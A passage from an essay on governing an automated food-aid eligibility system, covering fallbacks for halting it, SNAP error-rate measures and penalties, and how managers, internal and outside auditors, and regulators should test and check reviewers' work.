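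Stopping the system requires a fallback that staff have practised. The ICO suggests being ready to switch to a manual or partly manual process, and agreeing in advance how long the alternative will run. DLA Piper recommends asking who can pause the system and how quickly. The EDPS wants reviewers to be able to halt it without fear of reprisal when they suspect a general fault. One reviewer's suspicion could be mistaken, so a sensible rule for food aid would let any reviewer hold further refusals for a day while the named director decides what to do.

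If the directors decide to continue after a trigger, they should put their reasons in writing, as Flint's officials should have done.

SNAP shows why the choice of measure matters. States whose payment error rate reaches 6 per cent must submit a plan to correct the causes, according to the USDA. Under a recent law they must also pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of benefit costs, in most cases from as early as October 2027. Most AI guidance lacks a numerical trigger with a penalty like this one. But the SNAP trigger applies to payment errors, so a state could lower its risk of a penalty by refusing applicants whose claims look doubtful.

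A separate measure covers households whose benefits a state denied, ended or suspended. The national rate rose from 23 per cent in 2016 to 44.5 per cent in 2023, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. In 2024 Idaho reported 18 per cent and Georgia 82 per cent, according to the agency's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*.

These figures count a case as an error if the decision was wrong, or if the state failed to follow its procedures, sent an unclear notice or acted late. A director who saw 44.5 per cent could not tell whether families were wrongly losing food aid or receiving unclear notices. The food-aid agency should report wrongful refusals on their own line and faults in notices on another.

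### Who checks the checks

Managers should run the tests, provide enough reviewers and correct the faults they find. GAO judged TSA by the US government's internal-control standards, which require managers to identify the information they need, get it on time from reliable sources, monitor the results and act on them. TSA fell short because it did not analyse the X-ray test results for national trends or track whether airports had carried out recommendations from the covert tests. A busy aid agency could easily make the same mistakes. TSA agreed to analyse the trends and track the recommendations.

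Internal auditors should check that the managers' figures are accurate. They can draw their own sample of logs, confirm that nobody leaked the seeds, and compare the number of tests planned with the number reported. They should not write the seeds or settle disagreements in second reviews, because they would then be auditing their own work. They also need a direct line to the directors, since a manager whose bonus depends on speed may not want to report a catch rate of 30 per cent.

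Outside auditors should repeat some of the tests without the agency's help, as TSA's contractor did at the airports. They are also freer to examine the directors, for example by checking whether a past trigger led to any action. GAO's use of fictitious applicants shows that a public auditor can test a live benefits system. Testing food aid this way in a war zone would be harder, because an invented family needs a plausible home and neighbours, and a tester caught with a false identity could be in danger.

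Regulators set the legal standard and can compel an organisation to meet it, but they do not need to run every test themselves. Ofqual oversees marking while the exam boards choose and run their own checks, and the USDA rechecks part of the states' sample. The ICO's toolkit lists things an inspector can request, including the test plan, the log of overrides with reasons, and evidence that caseloads are manageable. It includes "mystery shopping", in which someone feeds misleading information into the process, only as an option to consider.

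The EDPS describes its checklist as a self-assessment tool, and completing it does not prove that an organisation complies with the law. An inspector should ask for the test results behind each tick. If reviewers catch 95 per cent of the errors that the agency seeded but only 60 per cent of those that an outside auditor seeded, the inspector should ask who chose the agency's set.
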